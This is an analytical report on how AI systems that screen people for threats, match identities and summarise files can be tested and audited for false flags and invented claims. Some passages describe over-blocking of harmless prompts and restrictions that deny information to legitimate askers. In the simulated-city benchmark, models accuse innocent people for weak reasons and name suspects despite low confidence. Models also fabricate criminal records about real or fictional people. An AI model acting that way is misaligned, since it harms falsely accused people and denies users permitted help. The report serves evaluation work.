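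The first argument for restraint is privacy. Particle.news reports that OpenAI's staff were divided, with some pushing for more referrals and others warning that these would harm users' privacy. People tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone else, and most of those who write about killing someone will never try. If users learn that a chat can bring the police, some will stop confiding in a program that might have calmed them or persuaded them to get help. The company would also lose its chance to notice the few who are serious.

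Reporting may also become less accurate as people learn about it. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on a private computer, where no company reads the conversations. Someone planning a murder has a strong reason to switch to one, while someone who is only venting doesn't and may not even know that staff can read the chats. Over time, the people companies report could include fewer attackers and more people who were only venting.

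Dozens of plaintiffs are suing OpenAI over harm that it allegedly failed to prevent, which gives companies another reason to report too many people. A harmless user whom a company reports may never find out why the police came, so he is less likely to sue. Companies will therefore tend to lower their threshold for reporting until they feel safe from lawsuits, and that threshold may be well below the point at which reporting does more good than harm.

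Police time is limited too. Officers around the world can look carefully into two referrals a day. If companies reported threats of violence as often as OpenAI reports child exploitation, about 700 times a day, the police would have to decide which reports to read first. A report as specific as the one about the Florida analyst could wait behind hundreds of vague ones.

Reporting is easiest to justify when a user names a victim and describes preparations, and hardest when the messages are violent but vague. Flexible criteria mostly add vague cases. Some of those will be real threats, as Tumbler Ridge was, so the argument for including them depends on how many wrong reports accompany each real threat.

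Companies can also respond to a vague threat without calling the police. OpenAI said in October that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems to be fixating on violence, and that it might pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Since July, it has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*. A novelist who loses a chat by mistake suffers much less than one who gets a visit from the police, so a much lower probability of a real threat can justify ending a chat. But this does little to stop a determined attacker, and the Tumbler Ridge shooter had already lost an account before the attack.

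OpenAI is also limiting what ChatGPT will say about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. This avoids wrong flags entirely, because the company doesn't have to decide who is dangerous. But every historian, journalist and worried parent who asks gets less information, though the harm to each is small.

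## How can a test before deployment show that wrong flags are rare enough?

An agency can weigh wrong flags against missed threats only if it knows how often its model makes each mistake. It has to decide what "rare enough" means before the test, because afterwards almost any result can look acceptable. Suppose it plans to screen 100 million people and has the staff to check 10,000 flags. A false-positive rate of 0.01% would produce about 10,000 wrong flags and take up all of the staff's time, so the test has to show that the model's rate is lower than that.

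### What counts as a mistake

"Does this file contain a serious statement of intent to hurt someone?" is a better test question than "Is this person dangerous?" because trained readers can usually agree on the answer, whereas often nobody can ever check whether a person is dangerous. But a test of this question measures only how well a model finds such statements, so an agency whose model passes can't advertise it as a detector of future attackers.

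The agency also has to choose whether to count messages, accounts or people. Suppose a school's software wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless messages, and each student sends 2,000 harmless messages a year. If errors are independent, the software would wrongly flag about 18% of students at least once that year (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰), even though the vendor could truthfully advertise an error rate of one in 10,000 messages.

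If a flag sends an officer to a person's home, the test should count errors per person. The testers should run the model on everything it would read about each person over the relevant period and record one mistake if any of it produces a wrong flag. They also need a rule for accounts that a whole family shares.

### Choosing the harmless people

The harmless cases should be a random sample of the population that the agency will screen. For visa holders, that means real visa files in every language the applicants use, with the clerks' mistakes left in. Files that testers invent are usually too tidy and may lack the things that cause errors, such as Peter Novak's namesake or a joke that makes no sense in translation.

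A random sample will contain few of the people a model is most likely to misjudge, such as novelists, people who joke when they are angry, and journalists like Ahmad Zaidan, whose travels may have made his phone look like a courier's. Testers should collect extra cases like these but keep them separate from the random sample.

Suppose these difficult cases make up 1% of the harmless population, and a model wrongly flags 20% of them and 0.05% of everyone else. Its overall false-positive rate is about 0.25%, and 80% of its wrong flags fall on that 1%. A random sample of 1,000 people would include only about ten difficult cases, too few to reveal the problem. A test on difficult cases alone would reveal it but would give a rate of 20%, which is 80 times the overall rate. With both samples, the testers can weight each group's rate by its share of the population to estimate the overall rate.

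### Finding out who is harmless

When threats are very rare, nearly everyone in a random sample is harmless, so testers need to read only the files that the model flags. This makes large tests practical, because the model can process 300,000 files and people read only a few hundred of them.

The readers should get those files mixed with unflagged ones and without the model's explanations, because people tend to accept a machine's verdict. If they wrongly confirmed 30% of the false flags, a true false-positive rate of 1% would appear to be 0.7%. Testers should also keep the files on which readers disagree, since those are probably the hardest for the model. They can calculate the error rate twice, first treating the disputed people as harmless and then as threats.

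Official records may be wrong too. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes a test of facts about people in which some of the "correct" answers were out of date. For example, the model could correctly name more of a well-known person's children than the answer key listed. The test counted such answers as hallucinations, so the measured hallucination rate was too high. In a threat test, an outdated record could instead make the measured error rate too low. If a court has cleared someone but the database still shows a conviction, a wrong flag would count as correct.

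### Fixing the settings first

The testers should choose the threshold, the wording of the prompt and the version of the model before they see any results. Otherwise they may select a combination that did well only by luck. Suppose they try 20 wordings on 300 harmless files, and every wording has a true false-positive rate of 1%. Each wording has about a 5% chance of producing no wrong flags. If the results are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one wording will produce none, and the testers could present it as flawless.

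Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, found that thresholds chosen this way often fail. They tested models that return a score between 0 and 1 on tasks such as recognising harmful prompts. One of their methods used a batch of labelled examples to find the thresholds that kept missed harmful cases within a set limit, then chose the one with the fewest false positives. On new examples, the chosen thresholds exceeded the limit in 108 of 209 trials, though usually not by much. Testers can detect such failures by choosing the threshold on one set of files and measuring its error rate on another, unused set.

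### How many cases are enough

A model that wrongly flags nobody in a test may still have a substantial false-positive rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no wrong flags among n harmless people is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this value of p the 95% upper bound, because a higher rate would have produced at least one wrong flag more than 95% of the time.

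| False-positive rate to rule out | Harmless people needed if the model flags none | Harmless people needed if it flags one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 475 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,500 |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 300,000 | 475,000 |

An agency should plan to test more cases than the minimum, because a good model can fail a small test by bad luck. Suppose a model wrongly flags 1 in 300,000 harmless people, a third of the rate that the last row allows. It has only a 37% chance of making no wrong flags in a test of 300,000 harmless people. If the agency tested a million, it could allow up to four wrong flags and still rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000. The same model would pass that test about 76% of the time.

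Public test sets are far smaller, and in many of them about half the cases are harmful. In the six that Messoudi and Mansar used, between 44% and 67% of cases were positive. The largest of their moderation and safety tests had about 525 harmless cases. Even if a model wrongly flagged none of them, its true error rate on harmless cases could still be as high as about 0.6%, which would mean 600,000 wrong flags among 100 million people.

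A balanced test set also makes precision look much better than it will be in use. Suppose a model with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% judges 500 threats and 500 harmless people. It makes 450 correct flags and 25 wrong ones, so its precision is 95%. If only one person in 1,000 is a threat, the same model's precision is less than 2%. A balanced set can still help measure recall, which requires many real threats. If a model catches 80 of 100 threats, its true recall is probably between 71% and 87%.

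### Checking the most informative files

Investigating a case properly can take days, so testers have to choose which cases to investigate. Suppose a benefits agency runs a model on a million claims, the model flags 10,000 as possibly fraudulent, and the agency can investigate 2,000. A random sample of 2,000 claims would include only about 20 flagged ones. If two of those were fraudulent, the model's precision could be anywhere from 1% to 32%.

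In stratified sampling, the agency divides the claims into groups and investigates a larger share of the groups from which it most needs information:

| Group | Claims | Investigated | Frauds found | Estimated frauds in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Just below the threshold | 40,000 | 700 | 7 | 400 |
| Low scores | 950,000 | 300 | 0 | 0 |

The agency can now say that precision is between about 8% and 12%. It can also estimate that the model flagged 9,000 honest claims, a false-positive rate of 0.9%.

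The estimate of recall is much less certain. The model seems to have caught 1,000 of 1,400 frauds, or 71%. But finding no fraud in 300 low-scoring claims only shows that the rate there is probably below 1%, and 1% of the 950,000 low-scoring claims would be 9,500 more frauds, which would lower recall to about 9%. An agency might accept this uncertainty if it mainly worries about wrong flags, but it should investigate more of the low-scoring claims if it worries about missed fraud.

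### Correcting a total

Some agencies use a model to count something, such as how many police logs mention drug use. If they know the model's error rates, they can correct the count. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard formula for medical screening tests in 1978:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

Suppose a model flags 10% of logs, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The share of logs that are real cases is then (0.10 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or about 5.9%. In 10,000 logs, about 588 are real cases, and the model flags 529 of them. It also wrongly flags 471 other logs, for a total of 1,000 flags.

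The correction assumes that the error rates from the test also apply to the new logs. If the false-positive rate had risen to 9%, the true share would be only 1.2%. When threats are very rare, even a tiny error in the measured false-positive rate makes the estimate useless. If a model with a 1% false-positive rate screened 100 million people, 1,000 of whom were threats, an agency that had measured the rate as 0.9% would estimate about 103,000 threats. If it had measured 1.1%, its estimate would be negative.

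A newer method, prediction-powered inference, avoids relying on error rates from an earlier test. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. Reviewers read a random sample of the same files that the agency wants to count, and the agency uses their answers to correct the model's total. If a label is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the simplest version is:

estimated share = model's share in all files + average of (reviewer's label − model's label) in the sample

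Suppose a model flags 25% of 100,000 logs for signs of mental ill health. Reviewers read 500 of the logs and find that the model wrongly flagged 20 and missed five. The model's count in the sample was therefore 15 too high, which is 3% of 500, so the corrected share is 22%, with a 95% interval of about 20% to 24%. Without the model, the same 500 logs would give an interval of about 18% to 26%, and reviewers would have to read roughly 1,700 logs to get an interval as narrow as the first.

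The model helps less when the thing being counted is rare. With the error rates and the true share of 5.9% in the earlier example, prediction-powered inference would be barely more precise than using only the reviewers' labels.

Both methods can correct totals because wrong flags and missed cases cancel out in a sum. If a model wrongly flags 100 people and misses 100 others, its total is right, but it has misjudged 200 people. The Rogan–Gladen formula can show that 471 of 1,000 flags are wrong without identifying any of them, and the correction to the British police logs had the same limit. An agency could publish an accurate estimate of the number of dangerous students and still send an officer to Novak's home.

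### Asking again in different words

A test that runs each file only once can't distinguish a model that always misjudges the same 1% of harmless people from one that has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a tenth of them on each run. After ten runs, the first model would have wrongly flagged 1% of harmless people, and the second about 6.5%. Testers can find out which kind of model they have by running a few thousand files ten times each.

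Repeated runs can't replace a larger sample of people. Running 30,000 harmless files ten times produces 300,000 answers, but if the model tends to repeat its errors on the same files, a test with no wrong flags only rules out error rates above 1 in 10,000.

An agency could also act only when the model flags the same person in three separate runs. This would remove most random errors but no persistent ones, and it would miss some real threats that the model catches only sometimes.

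Testers should also try several wordings of the same question and change the order of the documents in each file. If the false-positive rate varies from 0.2% to 2% across these tests, and officials will type their own questions, the agency can't rely on the lowest figure. If the agency requires one wording, it can test that wording alone, but it has to repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model.

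### Abstention and risk budgets

Letting a model decline to judge unclear files can reduce wrong flags, but the benefit depends on what the agency does with those files. Suppose a model reads the files of 1,000 harmless people, flags five, declines to judge 100 and clears the other 895. Its false-positive rate is 0.5%. But if the agency investigates everyone the model doesn't clear, it will investigate 10.5% of these harmless people. Testers should therefore report how often the model declines to judge harmless people and what the agency will do in those cases.

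Messoudi and Mansar studied automatic systems that have no human to take the unclear cases. Such a system must either allow or block each prompt, and theirs blocks whenever it is unsure. They set a "risk budget", a limit on the share of allowed cases that are harmful. This share is called the false omission rate:

false omission rate = missed harmful cases ÷ all allowed cases

The budget limits missed threats, and it can increase wrong flags because the system blocks every uncertain case.

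The easiest way to set the threshold is to use the model's scores as probabilities, but this exceeded the budget in 42% of trials across budgets from 5% to 50%. With a budget of 15%, the system would allow every prompt with a score below 0.15, which would meet the budget if the scores were calibrated. In one test with that budget, 43% of the prompts that OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna allowed were harmful.

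Messoudi and Mansar had more success with Learn Then Test, another method that Angelopoulos helped to develop. It works in four steps:

1. The testers list possible thresholds in advance, starting with the strictest, which allows the fewest cases.
2. For each threshold, they count the labelled cases that the system would allow and how many of these are harmful.
3. They calculate the chance of seeing so few harmful cases if the true share were right at the budget. If the chance is 10% or less, the threshold passes.
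4. They stop at the first failure and use the least strict threshold that passed.

If none of the allowed cases is harmful, the number of cases needed is

n ≥ ln(0.10) ÷ ln(1 − budget)

For a 5% budget, that is 45 cases. The reasoning is the same as for the 3/n rule, but the bound is about 2.3/n because the testers accept a 10% chance of error rather than 5%.

Thresholds that passed this procedure exceeded the budget on new data in only 7.8% of trials. But in 129 of 282 trials, no threshold passed, so the system would have had to block everything. A threshold that passed could also block many harmless prompts. On one set of prompts with a 15% budget, every model that qualified blocked at least 33% of the harmless ones.

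This kind of budget would be almost useless for screening a whole population. If 1,000 of 100 million people are threats, a program that flags nobody has a false omission rate of 0.001%, well within the strictest budget in the study. An agency that wants to limit wrong flags should instead set a budget for the false-positive rate and leave people unflagged when the evidence is unclear. The agency could use the same statistical method, but it would need about 230,000 harmless cases with no wrong flags to certify a rate below 1 in 100,000.

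### OpenAI's test of an image classifier

OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document that describes how a model works and performs, for software that detects possible images of child sexual abuse. The software classifies images, not people, so its results can't show how often a language model wrongly labels someone as a threat. But its testers faced some of the same problems, because such images are rare and a wrong flag can lead to a serious false accusation.

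The card separates offline evaluation, which tests a classifier on a fixed set of correctly labeled images, from online evaluation, which tests it on images that people upload. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), the card explains that precision can differ greatly between the two. A test set with many abusive images will make precision look high, just as a test set that is half threats does. Real uploads may also include harmless pictures that the test set lacks, such as a parent's photograph of a child's rash for a doctor.

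OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new one would flag 48% fewer images while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Each flag would therefore be about 1.9 times as likely to be right (100/52). We can't tell from this ratio how many flags are wrong, because the share that are right could have risen from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 77%.

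A comparison like this takes fairly little work, because reviewers check only the images that at least one tool flags. They therefore can't find abusive images that both tools miss.

Three companies that tried the classifier early reported results that are hard to compare:

- At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. This is the precision of the strongest flags on one company's service, and weaker flags were probably wrong more often.
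- At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. A ban is a company's decision, so this isn't a measure of precision.
- SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. That is recall for one kind of material, and it doesn't show how many harmless drawings the classifier would flag.

A company that bans users would also need to know how often the classifier wrongly flags an account, because one person may upload thousands of family photographs and the classifier could wrongly flag any of them.

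The most worrying result is a difference in recall between racial groups, which an overall average could easily hide. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. Of 1,000 abusive images in each group, it would miss about 387 of Black children and between 97 and 155 in the other groups.

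ROOST also reports that the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested it on video. Both assessments of the card are favourable, but they aren't fully independent of each other or of the launch. ROOST built the classifier into its free review software, and Camille François, who co-wrote the assessment by Rodriguez and colleagues, works at ROOST.

Results for one classifier may not apply to another, even if both look for the same material. Some developers train their software on real abuse images, while others combine a nudity detector with software that estimates age. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* explains that the second approach can miss abuse if the child's face isn't visible. It might also flag an innocent picture of a toddler in the bath, because it shows both nudity and a child.

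Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to investigate the racial gap and show that it has narrowed, but they praise the company for publishing the figures. They say that other developers of these classifiers don't publish model cards, partly because they fear criticism or legal liability. A buyer who sees the gap in OpenAI's card might therefore choose a competitor's product whose gap is as large or larger.

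## How can invented claims and mistaken identity be tested for before deployment?

Suppose a model reads Peter Novak's file and correctly decides that he is not a threat, but its summary wrongly says he was once arrested in Nevada. A test that checks only the label counts this as a success, even though the next official to open the file will read about the arrest. A model could also correctly flag a man who is planning an attack, but base its decision on a threatening letter that it invented. Officers who look for the letter will find nothing and may drop the case.

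A model can also give the wrong label after stating the facts correctly. In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) tested whether language models could tell which bank customers were really on a sanctions list. One of them, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, wrongly cleared 24 listed people. In 17 of those cases its notes gave no reason to clear the customer, usually because it had correctly written that the name and birth date matched. Testers therefore need to score the label and the stated facts separately.

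### People who do not exist

An invented person is the easiest test subject, because anything the model reports about him is false. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of legal research tools, asked what Judge Luther A. Wilgarten had contributed to the law. Wilgarten is fictional, so any contribution a model named counted as a hallucination. An agency could invent a Radovan Teslik and ask the model "Is anything known about Radovan Teslik of Reno?" and "Why did the Reno police arrest Radovan Teslik?" The right answer to both is that nothing is known. Testers should first search for the name in case a real person has it.

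A question that presupposes an arrest is probably harder for a model than one that asks whether an arrest happened. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) measured the effect of such wording with 62,411 invented technical terms and names of events, places and creative works. Six models treated the invented thing as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. For the newer Gemini 3.6 Flash, tested on a smaller set of technical terms, the figures were 6% and 42%. An agency that tests only with the neutral question could badly underestimate how often its model will invent something.

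A refusal to answer can still contain a false claim. Jung and Gonen read 64 refusals and found false information about related subjects in 11 of them. A model might output "I know nothing about Teslik" and then describe a crime by someone with a similar name, so testers should read the whole reply.

The benchmark left out people's names, so its figures don't measure how often models invent biographies. But models that often declined to discuss invented things also tended to decline to discuss real but rare ones. Invented people may therefore be a reasonable substitute for obscure real people, whom testers can't easily research. The test also needs some people with real, documented records, because otherwise a model that always answered "nothing known" would get a perfect score.

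Developers have begun to run similar tests. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a test in which an open language model was asked, before its release, about a nonexistent lawsuit involving a private person. The model almost always rejected the premise, except in the one language tested that has little training text. The developers released it anyway, partly because it did better than other commonly used open models. That comparison doesn't establish that the model is safe enough for an immigration agency, whose files may be in languages with little training text.

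### Two people with one name

To test for mistaken identity, an agency can write three versions of Novak's file. In the first, the Nevada arrest record has his full birth date and passport number, so it is his. In the second, the record has a different birth date, so it belongs to someone else. In the third, the record has only a name and a birth year, so the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell whether it is his.

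*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) includes real cases of this kind among its 755,540 pairs of records from sanctions lists and similar databases. Human analysts judged most of the pairs. One pair consists of two men called Khalid Mehmood, both on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. They have different national ID numbers and fathers, but conventional matching software gave the pair a score of 0.98 out of 1.

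Language models did much better than the conventional software. When GPT-4o judged that two records matched, it was right 98.8% of the time. That figure is inflated because 77% of the pairs in the test did match. Among the pairs that did not match, GPT-4o wrongly merged about 4%, and the conventional software about 62%. These pairs include companies as well as people.

The test also allowed only two answers, "same" and "different". In their standard instruction, the researchers told models to answer "same" unless they found a contradiction, and not to treat missing information as a difference. That may suit sanctions screening, where a missed match can be illegal. In a police file, a model following the same instruction would attribute to Novak the arrest of any other Peter Novak whose record was too short to contradict his own.

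Models can distinguish namesakes when they have enough information. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) gave five models pairs of people from the history of the Mongol world, including five pairs of different people with identical names. Every model got all five wrong when given only the names. When given the historical sources, one model, Sol, got four right and declined to judge the fifth.

Shared acquaintances can mislead a model as much as a shared name. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) asked two Claude models whether 372 pairs of similar author names belonged to the same researcher, and the models agreed on only 42%. Both were confident of a match in seven cases, but one of those was Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim, two different people who had published with the same colleagues. Tests should therefore include pairs of brothers, flatmates and members of the same mosque or laboratory.

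Testers should also vary the length of the file. In *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models some verified records of a French company and asked whether a new record belonged to it. Qwen2.5-32B wrongly accepted 4.5% of records from companies with similar names when it had one verified record, and 36.8% when it had 16. The error rate rose by at least 13 percentage points in all eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5.

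One mistake also made the next more likely. When one of the four records in a company's profile belonged to a different company, Qwen3-32B accepted another record from that second company 65% of the time, compared with 33% when all four were correct. The effect of longer profiles did not appear in Czech and Bulgarian data, where a single record with a full address was enough to identify a company. If models treat people the same way, a namesake's arrest is most likely to end up in a file that is already long, and each wrong record will make further errors more likely.

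Huyut's sanctions test used 12,200 invented customers, including some who shared a listed person's name but had a clearly different birth date, and others whose surname was only similar. Of 1,653 innocent customers whose names had raised an alert, a simple rule that compared birth dates sent 298 to a human investigator. The three language models sent fewer (206, 86 and 7), mainly because they could distinguish similar surnames.

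Huyut found that a programming error in the test had made the models seem about as good as the rule at catching listed people. The error gave 21 of the invented listed customers birth dates that should have cleared them under the bank's policy, so the rule was marked wrong for correctly clearing them. Without those customers, the rule missed nobody, the models missed between 1.6% and 2.2% of listed people, and none of the models met the safety standard that Huyut had set in advance. Running a simple rule that should be perfect on part of a test is an easy way to find errors in the answer key.

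### People who were cleared, or were only there

Chatbots falsely described Martin Bernklau and Brian Hood as criminals because their names appeared beside other people's crimes. An agency can test for this error by writing six versions of one burglary file. A fictional man, Novak, is convicted in the first version and acquitted in the second. In the other four, he is the victim, a witness, the prosecutor or a journalist who covered the trial. The correct answer to "Does this person have a conviction?" is yes only for the first version. Testers can make the task harder by putting the acquittal 40 pages after the charge, or in a separate document.

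The best evidence on how models treat bystanders comes from a simulated city. *Kierston & KierstonBench* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) describes about 125,000 fictional residents of Allentown, Pennsylvania, whose phone, bank and number-plate records all follow from what they did. The researchers staged the crimes, so they knew who was guilty. They gave 16 recent models up to 20 minutes to search the records for the culprit.

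No model found the culprit in any of the five cases (three shootings, an explosion and an abduction). In 53 of 80 attempts, the model accused only innocent residents, and in almost all the others it declined to name anyone. The records may not have contained enough evidence to solve some cases, so declining was often the right answer.

The models often chose people for bad reasons. In the shootings, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 ranked suspects by whether they owned a gun, had a criminal record or had left the area. In the school shooting, they favoured armed adults who had left the area, but the attacker was a student who died at the scene. In the abduction, they picked passing drivers. They sometimes named a suspect despite recording low confidence in their notes.

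Three other cases tested whether models would believe a false witness, and most models did well. Fifteen of the 16 correctly blamed a caller who had falsely reported an armed man forcing his way into a house. But the caller was the culprit in all three cases, so a model that always accused the caller would have passed. A better test would pair each false caller with an honest one, since people who report crimes to the police are usually telling the truth.

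### Tracing each claim to its source

A summary can contain several claims in one sentence, so checkers first split it into single claims. They then look for the line in the file that supports each one. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses four labels: supported, irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual. For Novak's summary, the result might be:

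| Claim | Source line | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Novak rents a flat near campus | His lease | Supported |
| Novak keeps chemicals at home | An anonymous tip | Unverifiable |
| Novak has an arrest in Nevada | Arrest record of a Peter Novak born the same year | Unverifiable |
| Novak has made repeated threats against Ohio | One post about volleyball | Non-factual |

A careless checker would mark the second and third claims as supported because the file contains almost the same words. Testers should therefore ask whether the source exists, whether it makes the claim, and whether it is about this person. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a case in which ChatGPT falsely accused a professor of sexual misconduct and cited a nonexistent article.

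People can check a few hundred summaries this way, but larger tests usually rely on a second language model. Splitting the text into claims is the easier part of its job. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one misstated the original, but 13 made no sense on their own. A claim like "He was there in 2019" would have this problem because it doesn't identify the person or the place.

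Judging the claims is harder. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that the checking model sometimes approved a multi-part claim when the evidence supported only some parts, and sometimes accepted ambiguous or outdated evidence. Such a checker might approve "arrested and convicted" from an arrest record alone, or accept a charge that a court has since dismissed.

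A checker's own errors can also distort the result. Suppose 100 of 10,000 claims are false, and the checker catches 90 of them but rejects 2% of the true ones. It will reject 288 claims, of which 198 are true, so the summaries will seem to contain almost three times as many false claims as they do. Testers can measure these errors by planting known false claims in some summaries and having people check a sample of the verdicts.

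This kind of checking can still miss an omitted acquittal, because under an instruction like the one in *What are Models Thinking about?* (2025), a summary fails only if it contains something not in the document. Before the test, a human reader should list the facts each summary must include, and the testers should count how many are missing.

When a system works in several steps, testers also need the output of each step. ICE's tip tool, for example, can turn a tip in another language into an English summary. If "he works with chemicals" becomes "he makes chemicals", testers can find the mistake by comparing the summary with the tip. If the system translates first and then summarises, they can tell which step caused the mistake only by checking the translation. *VeriTrail* (2025) introduced a method for tracing errors this way.

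### Making "I don't know" worth more than a guess

The remedy for guessing that Kalai and colleagues proposed, a penalty for wrong answers, can match any level of confidence. If a wrong answer loses k points, a model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect p − k(1 − p) points from answering. That beats the zero points for "I don't know" when

p > k ÷ (k + 1)

| Points lost for a wrong answer (k) | Answering pays above |
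|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

An agency can set different penalties for different false claims, perhaps 4 points for naming the wrong employer and 99 for falsely reporting a criminal conviction.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) compared three commercial products that answer questions from a customer's documents, using 1,000 questions asked three times each. The documents did not contain the answers to 18 of the questions, so the products should have declined to answer them. Google's product answered these 98% of the time, OpenAI's 22% and CustomGPT.ai's 17%. Google's had the highest overall accuracy, but OpenAI's overtook it once wrong and unsupported answers lost four points.

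The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai. Their 18 questions are too few to separate the two lower rates, but the gap between those rates and Google's is too large to be chance. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed it, because all three products were right 97% to 98% of the time when they answered. An agency could run the same test by asking for the address of Novak's brother when Novak's file doesn't mention a brother.

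Public rankings now penalise wrong answers too, though often lightly. In AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test by the firm Artificial Analysis (*All evaluations*), a model scores zero if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones, so guessing raises its expected score when the guess is more than 50% likely to be right. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, but two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. A buyer who wants the fewest false claims might therefore choose a different model from a buyer who wants the most correct answers.

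Telling a model about the penalty doesn't ensure that it will respond sensibly. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) told small open models to answer only if they were more than 75% likely to be right. They declined 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. With that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% made almost no difference, so the models were responding to the option to abstain and not to the confidence threshold.

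Larger models do somewhat better. Moon recounts that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave four leading models such a rule, and the models declined to answer more often as the required confidence rose. But when the rule required 75% or 90% confidence, all four still scored worse than a program that never answered.

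Declining often is useful only if the model declines the questions it would get wrong. In the simulated city, GPT-6 Sol declined 13 of 32 tasks and averaged 0.93 out of 1 on the others, while GPT-6 Luna declined 22 and averaged 0.47. Testers should therefore report both how often a model declines and how well it scores on the remaining tasks, separately for different groups of people. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that several tests that reward declining, including AA-Omniscience, don't compare subgroups. Such a test could miss a model that invents more claims about people with Slovak names than about others.

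### How much a false claim matters

General hallucination tests usually count every false claim equally. Suppose two models each write 1,000 summaries, with 20 claims per summary. The first makes 200 false claims, of which 190 are trivial, such as a wrong street number, and ten are invented crimes. The second makes 100 false claims, but 50 are invented crimes. The second model would score better on an ordinary benchmark because it has half the error rate, although it falsely accuses people five times as often.

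An agency can sort possible errors by severity before the test and report each kind separately. People who know how officials use the files should do the sorting. A wrong street number is trivial in a biography, but in one of these files it could send armed officers to the wrong house.

Testers should also check whether a false claim changes the decision. They can correct only that claim in the file, then run the model several times on each version, because its answers vary. If Novak's score falls from 82 to about 45 when they remove the Nevada arrest, the arrest put him above the threshold of 70. They can run the same test on correct labels. If a real attacker's score falls below 70 without the invented letter, the model reached the right label by chance, because it relied on a false claim.

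Where officials make the decision, the testers can give one group the original summary and another the corrected one, then compare how many in each group would send an officer. A false claim that doesn't change the immediate decision can still do harm later. If the arrest raises Novak's score from 20 to 60, nobody will visit him, but one more misread joke could raise his score above 70.

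## What can audits of a working system find, and what does the law require?

A model that passed every test can still do badly in use. Officials may ask it questions that nobody tested, the people it screens may change how they write, and the vendor may replace it with a newer version. An audit of the working system can find such problems, but each method finds only some of them:

| Method | What it can estimate | Access the auditor needs |
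|---|---|---|
| Running the model silently beside the existing process | How its flags would differ from staff decisions | Live files and staff decisions |
| Rechecking a random sample of flags | Precision | Flagged files and independent evidence |
| Rechecking a random sample of unflagged people | Missed threats, and so recall | Files of people nobody suspects |
| Submitting paired inputs | The effect of one detail, such as a name | Only the ability to use the system |
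| Reading logs | What staff do with flags | Records of the model's output and of staff actions |
| Counting successful appeals | A minimum number of wrong flags | Appeal decisions |

### Looking for errors while the system runs

In a silent run, the model labels each new file, but officials work as usual without seeing the labels. Suppose staff mark 200 of 10,000 tips as urgent and the model marks 500, with 150 tips on both lists. The auditor reads the 400 tips that appear on only one list and finds that 20 of the model's extra 350 were urgent, as were 30 of the staff's extra 50. Switching to the model would catch 20 urgent tips that staff missed, lose 30 that they caught, and add 310 wrong flags overall. This comparison can't reveal urgent tips that both missed.

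A silent run also doesn't affect outcomes, because nobody acts on the model's flags. But the agency needs a rule for flags that seem to reveal an imminent attack, since few auditors would keep such a flag to themselves.

When the model is in use, the auditor can recheck a random sample of its flags. Suppose the model screens 2 million people's files in a year and flags 20,000 people. If 60 of a sample of 400 flags are correct, precision is about 15%, with a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 19%. About 17,000 of the year's flags were wrong, a false-positive rate of about 0.85%. The sample has to come from all 20,000 flags, because a sample of only the flags that analysts had confirmed would measure the model and the analysts together.

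The 1.98 million people whom the model didn't flag are harder to audit. If an auditor reads 3,000 of their files and finds no threats, the model could still have missed as many as 1,980, so its recall could be anywhere from about 60% to 100%. Even this rough estimate requires someone to read the files of 3,000 people who have given nobody a reason to suspect them.

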